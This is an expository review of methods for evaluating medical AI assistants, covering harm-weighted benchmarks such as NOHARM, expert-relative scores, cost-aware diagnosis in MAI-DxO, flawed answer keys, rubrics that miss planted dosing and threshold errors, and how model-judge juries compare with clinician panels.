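Net benefit as calculated above counts every missed emergency equally and covers only one decision. A management plan contains many decisions, and errors in them can range from trivial to fatal. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that weights each error by the harm it could do. The number of models and some of the results have changed since the paper's first version, so the figures here come from the latest version unless noted.

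NOHARM's 100 core cases are based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Eight language models listed good and bad things a doctor might do in each case. Physicians merged the duplicates and checked the rest, which left 4,249 options. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option separately from 1 to 9:

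- 7 to 9 means the doctor should do it, and leaving it out could cause mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm;
- 4 to 6 means the benefit is uncertain;
- 1 to 3 means the doctor should not do it, and doing it could cause severe (1), moderate (2) or mild (3) harm.

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on the options that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, but they count any three ratings within two points of each other as agreement. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would count as agreement even though they range from mild to severe harm, so requiring unanimity is a sensible precaution.

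The main score combines precision, the share of the recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes. Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. Suppose the physicians had rated three actions as appropriate for the invented man: an immediate scan (severe harm if omitted), a question about bleeding (moderate) and advice about his swollen leg (mild). A plan that included only the last two would have an unweighted recall of 2/3, or 67%. Its weighted recall would be (8 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1), or 27%, because it left out the scan.

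Wu and colleagues chose the 1:8:24 ratio by trying many sets of weights and picking one in a region where small changes barely affected the ranking of the models. They did not ask patients or doctors how much worse a severe error is, and the stability of the ranking doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. A hospital that uses the scores to choose an assistant should check whether its own weights would change the ranking.

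Across the 20 language models and four clinical tools in the main analysis, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the assistant's plan exactly and added nothing, so they are not rates of injury. The model judge that scored the answers also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. But even a generous reader would have trouble inferring a test that the answer doesn't mention, and a doctor under time pressure may not notice that it's missing.

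Scores on knowledge benchmarks only roughly predict models' safety scores. In the first version, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.64, so knowledge scores accounted for only about 40% of the variation in safety scores. The relationship may be different for the newer models.

The clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates of severe error. Krithik Vishwanath's team had found the opposite order at NYU Langone, where physicians preferred the general models' answers. The two studies used different questions, tools and measures, so both results could be right. How the tools were accessed may also have mattered. Wu and colleagues ran their main tests through direct software connections. When they typed a subset of the cases into the products by hand, every product they could compare scored lower, so a hospital should test the version its doctors will use.

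Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The 606 plans were scored the same way as the models' answers. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than without it, but still lower than leading models alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had adopted every suggestion, their plans would have scored higher than both the originals and GPT-5.4.

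That doesn't mean doctors should copy everything, because the score rewards complete plans, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors may not have thought they needed to write down. A length penalty hardly changed the ranking of the models, but Wu and colleagues report that check only for models, whose answers tend to be long anyway. The trial is good evidence that AI helped physicians write plans closer to what specialists wanted, but not that patients would have done better.

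### Scaling by disagreement between experts

NOHARM relies on options that specialists mostly agree about. When specialists disagree about a diagnosis, an evaluator can compare how often the assistant agrees with them to how often they agree with one another. For example, if physicians agree with one another only 70% of the time, an assistant that agrees with them 65% of the time comes close to matching them as often as another physician would.

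Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, turned this idea into two measures, relative precision and relative recall. They used 360 written dialogues between a doctor and a patient. People acted out half of them, and a language model played the doctor in the other half. Seven resident physicians each read every dialogue and listed three diagnoses, as did each model under test. For recall, two lists agree if they share at least one diagnosis. Precision depends on how many of the nine possible pairings between the lists match.

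Both measures divide the assistant's agreement with the experts by the experts' agreement with each other, and both come in two forms:

average form = assistant's mean agreement with each expert / mean agreement between pairs of experts

optimistic form = assistant's highest agreement with any expert / lowest agreement between any two experts

In the average form, a value above 1 means the assistant agrees with the experts more, on average, than they agree with one another. In the optimistic form, it means only that the assistant agrees with its closest expert more than the two most divergent experts agree with each other. Suppose three physicians agree with one another in 60%, 70% and 80% of cases, and an assistant agrees with them in 62%, 65% and 68%. The assistant scores 65/70, or 0.93, in the average form and 68/60, or 1.13, in the optimistic form, so it passes only the optimistic test.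 A "hardness" setting blends the two forms, so readers need to know which value a study used.

DeepSeek-V3 did best in the comparison, but its lead over GPT-4o and GigaChat-Max was too small to mean much. Two other models scored below 1 even on the optimistic form of recall.

With this kind of scaling, a poor panel makes an assistant look good. If an assistant is right 75% of the time, experts are right 70% of the time, and no two of them ever give the same wrong diagnosis, then two experts agree in 49% of cases and the assistant agrees with an expert in 52.5%, a ratio of 1.07. If the experts were right only half the time, the same assistant's ratio would rise to 1.5. Conversely, when the experts share a misconception, an assistant that gives the right diagnosis loses points. Relative scores are useful when no later test can settle the diagnosis, but when one can, the evaluator should also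 report plain accuracy.

These measures also depend on deciding when two differently worded diagnoses are the same. Kopanichuk and colleagues trained software to do this and report 98% accuracy. But most pairs of diagnoses don't match, so that figure overstates how well the software works, much as 99% did for assistant A. The software's precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.90. One of their example matches pairs pelvic inflammatory disease with interstitial cystitis, which affect different organs and need different treatment.

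### Test costs and comparison groups

The measures so far all start from a finished description of the patient. In practice, a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and an assistant could raise its accuracy by ordering every test. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tried to account for this in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and requests more information from a language model that holds the case file. If the file doesn't contain the result of a requested test, that language model generates a plausible one, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the test was irrelevant.

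Each visit costs $300, and software looks up every test in a 2023 price list from a large American health system. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues for cheaper tests. The preprint gives these results:

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
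| MAI-DxO with o3, cost-conscious | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The cost-conscious version of MAI-DxO is barely more accurate than o3 but costs less than a third as much, so its advantage is obvious only when cost is measured too. The most accurate version solves 5.6 more cases in every hundred than the cost-conscious one, at an extra $4,787 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying to identify a curable cancer, but not a condition that would clear up untreated.

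Nori and colleagues use price as a stand-in for other burdens, such as delay and invasive procedures, and say that their figures are not exact clinical costs. The measure is rough, since a biopsy can cost less than a harmless scan and still cause bleeding. The total also leaves out the cost of treating a patient for the wrong disease, because counting stops when the doctor or model commits to a diagnosis. All 304 patients had conditions notable enough to publish, so the exercise can't show how often MAI-DxO would pursue a rare disease in someone who had nothing seriously wrong.

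The human comparison needs as much care as the costs. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the physicians in the 2025 version were 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, with newer results. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports accuracy for more than one human comparison:

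| Cases | Physicians | Physicians' accuracy | MAI-DxO's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | Without references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| Journal cases | With textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Emergency department cases | Individual physicians | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which fits the second row. The comparison in that row is fairer than the one in the first, because few doctors would take on a baffling case without looking anything up. It may be the right comparison for a clinic with no specialists nearby. A large hospital, however, would pass such cases to specialists or discuss them as a team. The study included no specialist teams, so the 83% doesn't show whether MAI-DxO would add anything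 there.

The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, so the smaller ratio in that row is probably more useful for most hospitals. It is still larger than the ratios of 1.2 and 1.3 between o1 and the two physicians at triage in Brodeur and colleagues' study of real emergency records. The two studies used different models, patients and doctors, and the doctors in Microsoft's exercise had to request information through an unfamiliar system instead of reading a chart. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will independently assess the same patients. That study could also measure false alarms if it includes patients who turn out to have nothing serious.

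## Errors that automatic scores miss

Sensitivity, net benefit and harm-weighted scores all depend on each answer being marked correctly. When there are thousands of answers, software usually marks them by comparing their wording with a reference, checking them against an answer key or applying a rubric. Any of these methods can give a dangerous answer the same score as a safe one, and an error in the key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

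### Text overlap

Text-overlap metrics count matching words, but a single word can decide whether advice is safe. Suppose the reference answer for the invented 62-year-old is "Do not wait for a D-dimer result before sending this man for a CT scan of his lung arteries today." ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, measures how many of the reference's words appear in the same order in the output. An assistant that leaves out "not" gives the opposite advice but reproduces the other 19 of the 20 words in order, so it scores 0.95. "Skip the blood test and go straight to CT pulmonary angiography" is sound advice, but it scores 0.05 because it shares only "CT" with the reference.

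Changing a dose from 80 mg to 800 mg also alters just one word, and one word affects the score less in a longer answer. To test rubrics, Farrow and colleagues planted dosage errors in answers, changing at most six tokens (words or fragments of words). The typical original answer had 492 tokens. If it were the reference, changing six tokens would lower the share of matching tokens by about 1%.

BERTScore penalizes the accurate paraphrase less, because it pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. But the average barely changes when "not" is removed, since the other 19 words still have near-perfect matches.

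*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with specialists' ratings. Seven language models answered 25 questions that patients ask about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases. Three specialists, who didn't know which model had written which answer, rated the accuracy of all 175 answers from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.85). GPT-4's answers averaged 4.77, so the researchers used them as the reference and scored the other 150 against them.

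The table gives the Spearman correlation between each automatic score and the specialists' average rating. The correlation is 1 when both rank the answers in the same order and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

| Automatic score | Correlation with specialists |
|---|---|
| METEOR (text overlap) | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L (text overlap) | 0.33 |
| BLEU (text overlap) | 0.36 |
| BERTScore (text overlap) | 0.41 |
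| Four open-weight model judges | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.76 |

Text overlap was also a poor guide to which model was better. The specialists gave Mistral's answers an average of 3.43 and those of a small Llama model 2.93, but both models had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.22.

Zhao and colleagues didn't alter any doses or negations, so the study doesn't show how much of the weak correlation comes from small, dangerous differences and how much from harmless differences in wording. GPT-4 also had an advantage as a judge, because it compared other models' answers with reference answers it had written itself. Still, the specialists had rated those reference answers highly, and the overlap metrics did much worse using the same ones.

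### Wrong answer keys

An answer key avoids the problem of wording only if the key is right and the software can recognise a correct answer. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) describes a benchmark that met neither condition. Its 400 questions cover 43 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. They test whether a system can distinguish conditions a patient has from those the patient once had, might have or has only a family history of. For example, a note might say "patient denies chest pain, sister had MI at 45", and a careless reader could record both chest pain and a heart attack (MI) as the patient's own.

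Software generated most of the reference answers from the notes, and a physician made 54 corrections. A second program scores each system's answer by searching for keywords such as "denies" or "possible".

Stinard, an emergency physician, audited two systems' answers to 120 questions without knowing which systems had produced them. The keyword scorer agreed with Stinard on 54.2% of the answers (kappa 0.18). It accepted 13 answers that Stinard considered wrong and rejected 97 that Stinard considered correct. Stinard traced about 61 of these rejections (63%) to errors in the reference answers rather than in the keyword matching.

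Only 44% of the reference answers in the audit were fully correct. To a doctor, phrases such as "history of heart failure" usually mean that the patient has a chronic condition, but the software repeatedly recorded the condition as resolved. A model that correctly said the patient had heart failure was therefore marked wrong. None of the audited reference answers about changes between hospital stays was fully correct, because the software had confused drugs ordered on the ward with drugs prescribed at discharge.

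Stinard designed the benchmark, built one of the two systems and founded a company exploring uses for the technology, so the audit needed outside confirmation. Two other physicians reviewed a sample of 100 answers and found defects in 61% and 64% of the reference answers. Their reviews support the finding that the answer key was poor, but the 63% figure is based on Stinard's judgement alone.

The keyword scorer also gave credit for refusals. One version of the system looked up facts without using a language model and replied to more than 98% of the questions with a stock refusal. It scored 99.1% on the questions about negation, because the refusals happened to contain the right keywords. Its overall score was 27.2%, higher than the 21.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored without access to the records. Stinard treats the refusing system's real score as zero, and anyone who read a few of its answers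 would have done the same.

These faults probably inflated the benchmark's main result, the gain in Claude's accuracy from using Stinard's system for searching the records. By the keyword score, the gain was 39.5 percentage points. When the two outside physicians judged answers to 50 questions, the share that both accepted was 22 points higher with the system (95% confidence interval 5 to 32). One of the two, a resident, found almost no difference, accepting 66% of answers with the system and 64% without it. The system probably does improve Claude's answers, but the size of the measured gain depends heavily on who or what marks them.

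A much cleaner answer key is possible. *ObGynLongBench*, by Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), has 1,500 multiple-choice questions drawn from the records of 976 pregnancies at one hospital. The researchers had a language model extract decision rules from textbooks and guidelines, such as how to respond to a given test result at a given stage of pregnancy. The rule that fitted a patient's situation determined the correct option, and other models checked that the records supported it.

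Three obstetrics and gynaecology residents who had not helped build the benchmark then reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions, each with the patient's full record up to that point. By majority vote, they judged 96 answer keys correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. All three agreed on 90 of the 100.

The residents accepted a larger share of the keyed answers than the ClinicalBench reviewers did, and a likely explanation is how the researchers made the keys. A guideline can settle what to do about a test result, whereas ClinicalBench used software to interpret the ambiguous phrases its questions were about. Seeing the keyed answer while they judged it may also have made the residents more willing to accept it, but this is a less likely explanation for the difference, because the ClinicalBench reviewers also saw the answers they rated and rejected more than half.

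One wrong answer in a sample of only 100 from the answer key is compatible with a true error rate of around 5%, not counting the uncertain ones. Even that rate is low enough to trust the benchmark's larger differences. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, answered 79.1% of questions correctly when it received the relevant evidence and 68.7% when it had to find the evidence in the full record. The answer key was the same both times, so a few errors in it are unlikely to explain a ten-point drop.

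### Errors planted in rubric-scored answers

Rubrics can score answers that are worded differently and questions that have more than one correct answer, but they check only what their writers thought to include. In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues measured how much this matters by planting single errors in otherwise unchanged answers. They used the benchmarks HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. LiveMedBench takes its cases from real medical questions online and uses model-written rubrics.

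OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two other models identified which of 13 error types could plausibly fit each answer, and another model inserted the error. Software checked that the edit was small, and another model checked that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment and that the text still read naturally. A model judge then scored the original and altered answers separately against the benchmark's rubric.

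If the rubric registers the error, the original should score higher. The researchers summarised the results with paired AUROC, named after a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of pairs that tie

A paired AUROC of 1 means the original always wins, and 0.5 is chance. On HealthBench, the original won 31.1% of pairs and tied in 57.7%, so the paired AUROC is 0.311 + 0.577/2, or about 0.60.

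| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Altered answer higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. HealthBench Professional, which has the shortest rubrics, did worst, barely above chance. Some of the wins and losses are noise from the judge. When the same model marked the HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13% of them switched between win, tie and loss, although the overall rates hardly changed.

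Farrow and colleagues checked whether the planted errors were serious enough for a tie to matter. They showed 117 of the HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers looked at each pair, and in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one answer about a child's ear infection, the altered version suggested aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Both reviewers objected because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in children.

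The reviewers saw the two versions side by side, with the changed text highlighted. Their verdicts are good evidence that rubrics miss errors that matter, but they don't show that a clinician who read only the altered answer would have noticed the aspirin. The 80.3% may also be somewhat high, because every pair contained a planted error and there was no test of how often the reviewers would say yes to a harmless edit.

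The next table compares the reviewers' opinions with the HealthBench scores for eight of the error types. The last column shows how often the rubric had no case-specific criterion related to the error, according to a panel of three language models.

| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Original scored higher | No related criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 24% |
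| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 56.7% | 47% |
| Omission | 94% | 33.6% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 72% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 88% |

A threshold error is a wrong cut-off, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. In all 18 reviews of threshold errors and all 18 of dose errors, reviewers said the change could affect care, yet the rubrics distinguished these answers from the originals hardly better than chance. Reviewers disagreed more about fabricated evidence. In one pair, the altered answer attributed a correct statistic about hair transplants to an invented study. A physiotherapist thought the false citation would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to agree to surgery.

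These results don't measure how often HealthBench misses errors that models make on their own. The overall figures depend on the mix of planted errors, and fabricated evidence, which the rubrics rarely penalise, accounts for 23% of the HealthBench pairs. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some may have contained other mistakes. A high rubric score doesn't show that an answer is free of dangerous errors, but rubric scores can still separate a good assistant from a bad one, because a bad one will also fail many of the criteria that doctors did write.

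### Why the rubrics missed them

Automatic scores missed these errors mainly because, for 66% of the altered HealthBench answers, the rubric had no case-specific criterion related to the error. The rubric for the invented man also has no criterion about dose, so an answer could recommend ten times the right dose of anticoagulant and still get full marks.

His doctors could add a criterion for the dose, but they would need others for how often and for how long he takes the drug, and for the level of kidney function at which the dose should change. Urgency is easier to anticipate. A doctor writing a rubric for a man with chest pain knows that the answer should include advice to go to hospital, which probably explains why the rubrics detected under-triage most often.

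Even a related criterion may not catch the error. The panel counted a criterion as related to a dose error if it referred to the drug, so "Recommends an anticoagulant" would qualify, although an answer can meet it with either the right or the wrong dose. On their own, the criteria related to dose errors had a paired AUROC of only 0.616.

Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't help unless they check the right facts. HealthBench rubrics with more criteria produced fewer ties between the original and altered answers, but many of the broken ties favoured the altered answer. Excluding ties, the original scored higher about 88% of the time under the shortest rubrics (two to six criteria) and 68% under the longest (16 or more). When a criterion is unrelated to the error, the two answers can score differently on it only because the judge marked inconsistently or the edit changed something else, and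 either can favour the altered answer.

A better model judge catches some errors but not others. Farrow and colleagues had three models mark another set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs:

| Model judge | All errors | Unsupported extra diagnosis | Wrong threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.608 | 0.512 | 0.549 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.619 | 0.634 | 0.537 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.656 | 0.780 | 0.539 |

Gemini did far better than GPT-4.1 at penalising an unsupported extra diagnosis, perhaps because it applied broad criteria about accuracy more critically. None of the three judges did much better than chance at penalising a wrong threshold. A hospital that switched to the best judge overall would gain about five points of paired AUROC, but a wrong threshold would still rarely lower the rubric score.

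A separate experiment by the same team shows how far specific criteria can make up for a weak judge. It used 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a collection of medical hallucinations. One rubric had 12 generic criteria, such as "medically accurate". The other listed about 29 mostly factual criteria for each question, which gave the judge medical knowledge it would otherwise have needed to have already. Switching from the generic to the detailed rubric raised the paired AUROC of the small model Qwen3-14B from 0.583 to 0.785, and that of GPT-4.1 from 0.794 to 0.826.

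The detailed rubric distinguished between answers mostly through its fact-checking criteria. On the hardest pairs, removing those criteria raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. But the software that wrote the rubric had access to the research abstract from which the correct answer came. A doctor writing criteria for a new patient has no such document, so detailed rubrics would probably do less well in ordinary use.

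### Two attempted repairs

Farrow and colleagues first wrote one negative criterion, worth −7 points, for each of the 13 error types and had the judge, GPT-4.1, apply them to both the original and the altered HealthBench answers. It detected 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, 86.4% of the over-triage and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omissions. Naming a type of error evidently doesn't help much when detecting it requires comparing the answer with the correct dose or with what it should have included.

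The judge rarely faulted the original answers on the new criteria, except for failing to seek information, which it found in about 45% of them. Its success at detecting fabricated evidence was also misleading, because it usually labelled real studies as fabricated too. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the judge still labelled the evidence in 29 of them as fabricated, in one case because 2026 was "in the future". It made the same mistake with 8 of 10 answers that cited real studies from before 2024. In a clinic, a check like this would penalise assistants for citing real research.

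The other repair gave the judge outside evidence. For 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied, GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, searched Google for each one and decided whether the results supported it. The planted error appeared among the claims in 88.7% of the altered answers, and the judge flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those. Overall, the judge caught about 78% of these errors, which the rubrics had missed completely.

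However, the judge also flagged the corresponding claim in 55.3% of the original answers, before anyone had altered it. Nobody checked whether those claims were false, so some of the flags may have been deserved. The comparison is still sobering for particular types of error:

| Planted error | Flagged after the error | Flagged in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 100% | 54% |
| Wrong dose | 83% | 56% |
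| Under-triage | 69% | 62% |
| Wrong threshold | 61% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers every altered answer of that type, including those where the error never appeared among the claims. For thresholds and under-triage, a flag is weak evidence that the answer contains the planted error. If the judge flagged other claims as often as it flagged these originals, a typical answer would get about 18 warnings, and a clinician would have to check each one.

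Searching a curated medical library instead of Google might reduce the false alarms, but it would not help with omissions, which accounted for most of the severe errors in NOHARM. The researchers left omissions out of this test because when an answer leaves out a warning, there is no claim to look up.

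## Model judges compared with clinician panels

Model judges miss some dangerous errors even with a detailed rubric. Evaluators still use them because ten assistants tested on 300 patients produce 3,000 diagnoses, and few hospitals can spare two specialists to read them all. Clinicians also miss errors and disagree with each other, so a reasonable test is whether a model judge agrees with a clinician panel about as well as a second panel would.

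### Building a model judge

The prompt for a model judge usually contains the output to score, the criteria, a definition of each score and often a reference answer. For the invented 62-year-old with the suspected clot, the prompt might include the assistant's plan and, as the reference, a chest physician's plan. It might define a safety score of 1 as meaning that following the assistant's plan could kill him, and 5 as meaning that the risk is minimal. The reference makes the task much easier because the judge only has to detect that the physician's plan goes straight to the scan while the assistant's plan delays it for a D-dimer test. Without the reference, the judge would have to identify the delay as an error on its own.

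*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of developing and validating a judge for AIVA, a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions before and after operations. The judge's prompt contained the patient's question, AIVA's answer, the type of operation, excerpts from approved guidance and a decision tree. The judge first checked whether the question was within AIVA's scope. If it was, the judge assessed whether the answer was accurate, complete and safe. If it wasn't, the judge assessed whether AIVA had properly declined or redirected the patient. The prompt also included worked examples and rules for borderline cases, such as questions about wound drains.

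Two physicians put 132 made-up questions to AIVA and classified its answers. The team compared the model judge's classifications with the physicians', revised the judge's prompt where they differed, then froze the prompt and ran it on 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Testing on new exchanges matters because a prompt tuned on one set of answers tends to look better on that set than on new ones. Two physicians from a group of three had independently classified each real exchange and settled disagreements by discussion.

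The judge chose the same category as the physicians for 93.1% of exchanges (kappa 0.85). It rejected 50 answers that the physicians considered correct and passed 35 of the 357 they considered incorrect, about one in ten. Its estimate of AIVA's overall accuracy was still good (71.1%, compared with the physicians' 72.2%), partly because these two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Both the judge and AIVA ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make some of the same mistakes, although the approved guidance should have reduced that risk.

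Few teams check their model judges carefully. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts, and another 21 involved between one and four. Only one study tested the judge for bias by race, sex or social status.

### The South African jury

The VALID project compared model judges with specialists on real hospital diagnoses. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) describes its data, which came from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis and the reasoning behind them. For each case, the panel then scored one language model's answer from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, differential, reasoning and patient safety. The panels also scored 30 of the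 ward doctors' diagnoses.

In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) tested a model jury on the same cases. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 each scored 3,334 diagnoses, and the jury's score was the average of the three. A second human panel rescored 30 of the models' diagnoses, which shows how closely two human panels agree.

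The jury received the first panel's diagnosis as the truth and scored the other diagnosis against it, without seeing the patients' records. (Rouillard and colleagues report that the jury also received the panel's reasoning, but Bassett and colleagues report that it did not.) The study therefore tests whether models can compare a diagnosis with a specialist's, which is easier than working out from the record whether a diagnosis is right.

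The table compares the jury and the second panel with the first panel. Rank correlation depends only on how each judge orders the diagnoses, while weighted kappa also falls when one judge is stricter than the other.

| Quality scored | Rank correlation, jury | Rank correlation, second panel | Weighted kappa, jury | Weighted kappa, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
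| Differential diagnosis | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury's ranking of the diagnoses was closer to the first panel's than the second panel's was, but the jury was much stricter. On average it scored diagnoses 0.9 to 1.3 points below the first panel, depending on the quality being rated, and its members rarely gave a 5. Because of this strictness, the jury's lead over the second panel almost disappears for diagnosis and safety when agreement is measured by weighted kappa. The second panel's figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 diagnoses. Its rank correlation of 0.40 for diagnosis has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.67.

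A judge's strictness does little harm to a ranking of assistants if the judge is equally strict with all of them. Rouillard and colleagues ranked eight sources of diagnoses by a weighted average of the diagnosis, differential and safety scores. The jury's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the panels' ranking, which means the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of sources in the same order. The jurors did not favour their own companies' models, scoring them at most 0.04 points higher than expected.

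### Missed dangers

A ranking can be right even if the jury overlooks a few lethal mistakes, so Rouillard and colleagues looked at dangerous diagnoses separately. They took the diagnoses that the first panel had scored 1 or 2 for safety, and counted a miss whenever another judge's score was at least three points higher. The jury missed 4.2% of these diagnoses and the second panel missed 16.7%. They estimated a 96.3% probability that the jury's true miss rate is lower than the second panel's.

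The paper gives these rates without counts, but its other figures are consistent with 2 misses out of 12 (17%) for the second panel and 4 out of 95 (4%) for the jury. If the second panel had caught one of its two misses, its rate would have halved. With so few cases, its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 48%. The result is encouraging for the jury, but it's weak evidence that specialists miss dangerous diagnoses four times as often.

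The definition of a miss also favours a strict judge. A judge that gave every diagnosis 1 for safety would never miss anything, but it would be useless. The jury scored safety almost a point lower than the first panel on average, so it was less likely to score three points higher. A fairer comparison would also count how many safe diagnoses each judge called dangerous.

Adding jurors did not reduce the misses. At least one juror missed each of eight dangerous diagnoses, and a majority missed five of them. The jury did slightly worse than o3 alone, which missed 3.2%. Averaging cancels errors only when the judges make different ones, and these three models' scores were highly correlated.

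Some misses had identifiable causes. In one, the panel considered a diagnosis risky because the patient was young for a stroke, but the jury wasn't given the patient's age. In another, the jury's assessment focused on the correct final diagnosis and didn't account for the danger of the wrong differential at admission. One apparent miss was the panel's mistake, since it had marked an answer down for omitting tuberculosis when the answer included it.

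### Calibration

Calibration converts a judge's scores to the scale that clinicians use. Rouillard and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with roughly the average score the panels gave to the same diagnoses. The only constraint is that raising the raw score can never lower the calibrated one. If the panels averaged 3.8 on diagnoses the judge scored 3, and 4.3 on those it scored 4, the judge's 3s would become 3.8 and its 4s would become 4.3.

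The team made a separate conversion for each juror and each quality. It fitted each conversion on four-fifths of the diagnoses that the panels had scored and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every diagnosis was used once for testing. After conversion, the average gap between the jury's and the panels' scores disappeared, and the jury's weighted kappa for diagnosis rose from 0.44 to 0.54. The jury's ordering of the diagnoses hardly changed.

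Individual scores remained imprecise after calibration. The root mean square error fell from 1.4 points to 1.0 for diagnosis and from 1.7 to 1.3 for safety, which is still large on a five-point scale. Calibrated scores are also poor for identifying dangerous outputs, because replacing scores with averages pulls extreme ones towards the middle. In Bassett and colleagues' results, 29 of GPT-5.1's 288 diagnoses had a raw score below 2, the study's threshold for serious risk. After calibration, only one fell below the threshold, even though the team had raised it to 2.5. Calibrated scores are therefore better for comparing an assistant's average with a clinician's, but raw scores are better for deciding which outputs a clinician should read.

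Calibration also assumes that the panel is right. The VALID team took 20 cases in which the panels and most models disagreed sharply, and asked its most senior physicians to diagnose them again after seeing both the panels' and the models' diagnoses. Against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels, though only the leads of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that a jury that uses a panel's diagnosis as its reference sometimes marks down correct answers. It doesn't show that models beat specialists in general, because the team chose these cases for their disagreement.

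### Results from other studies

The preprint *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller advantage for a jury of three models, which had an ICC of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with an average of 0.43 between clinicians. The confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the difference of 0.04 is weak evidence that the jury agreed with clinicians better than they agreed with each other. The figures come from only 56 outputs, made up of 31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients' questions, with no diagnoses. *Nature Medicine* published the project in March 2026 as *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*.

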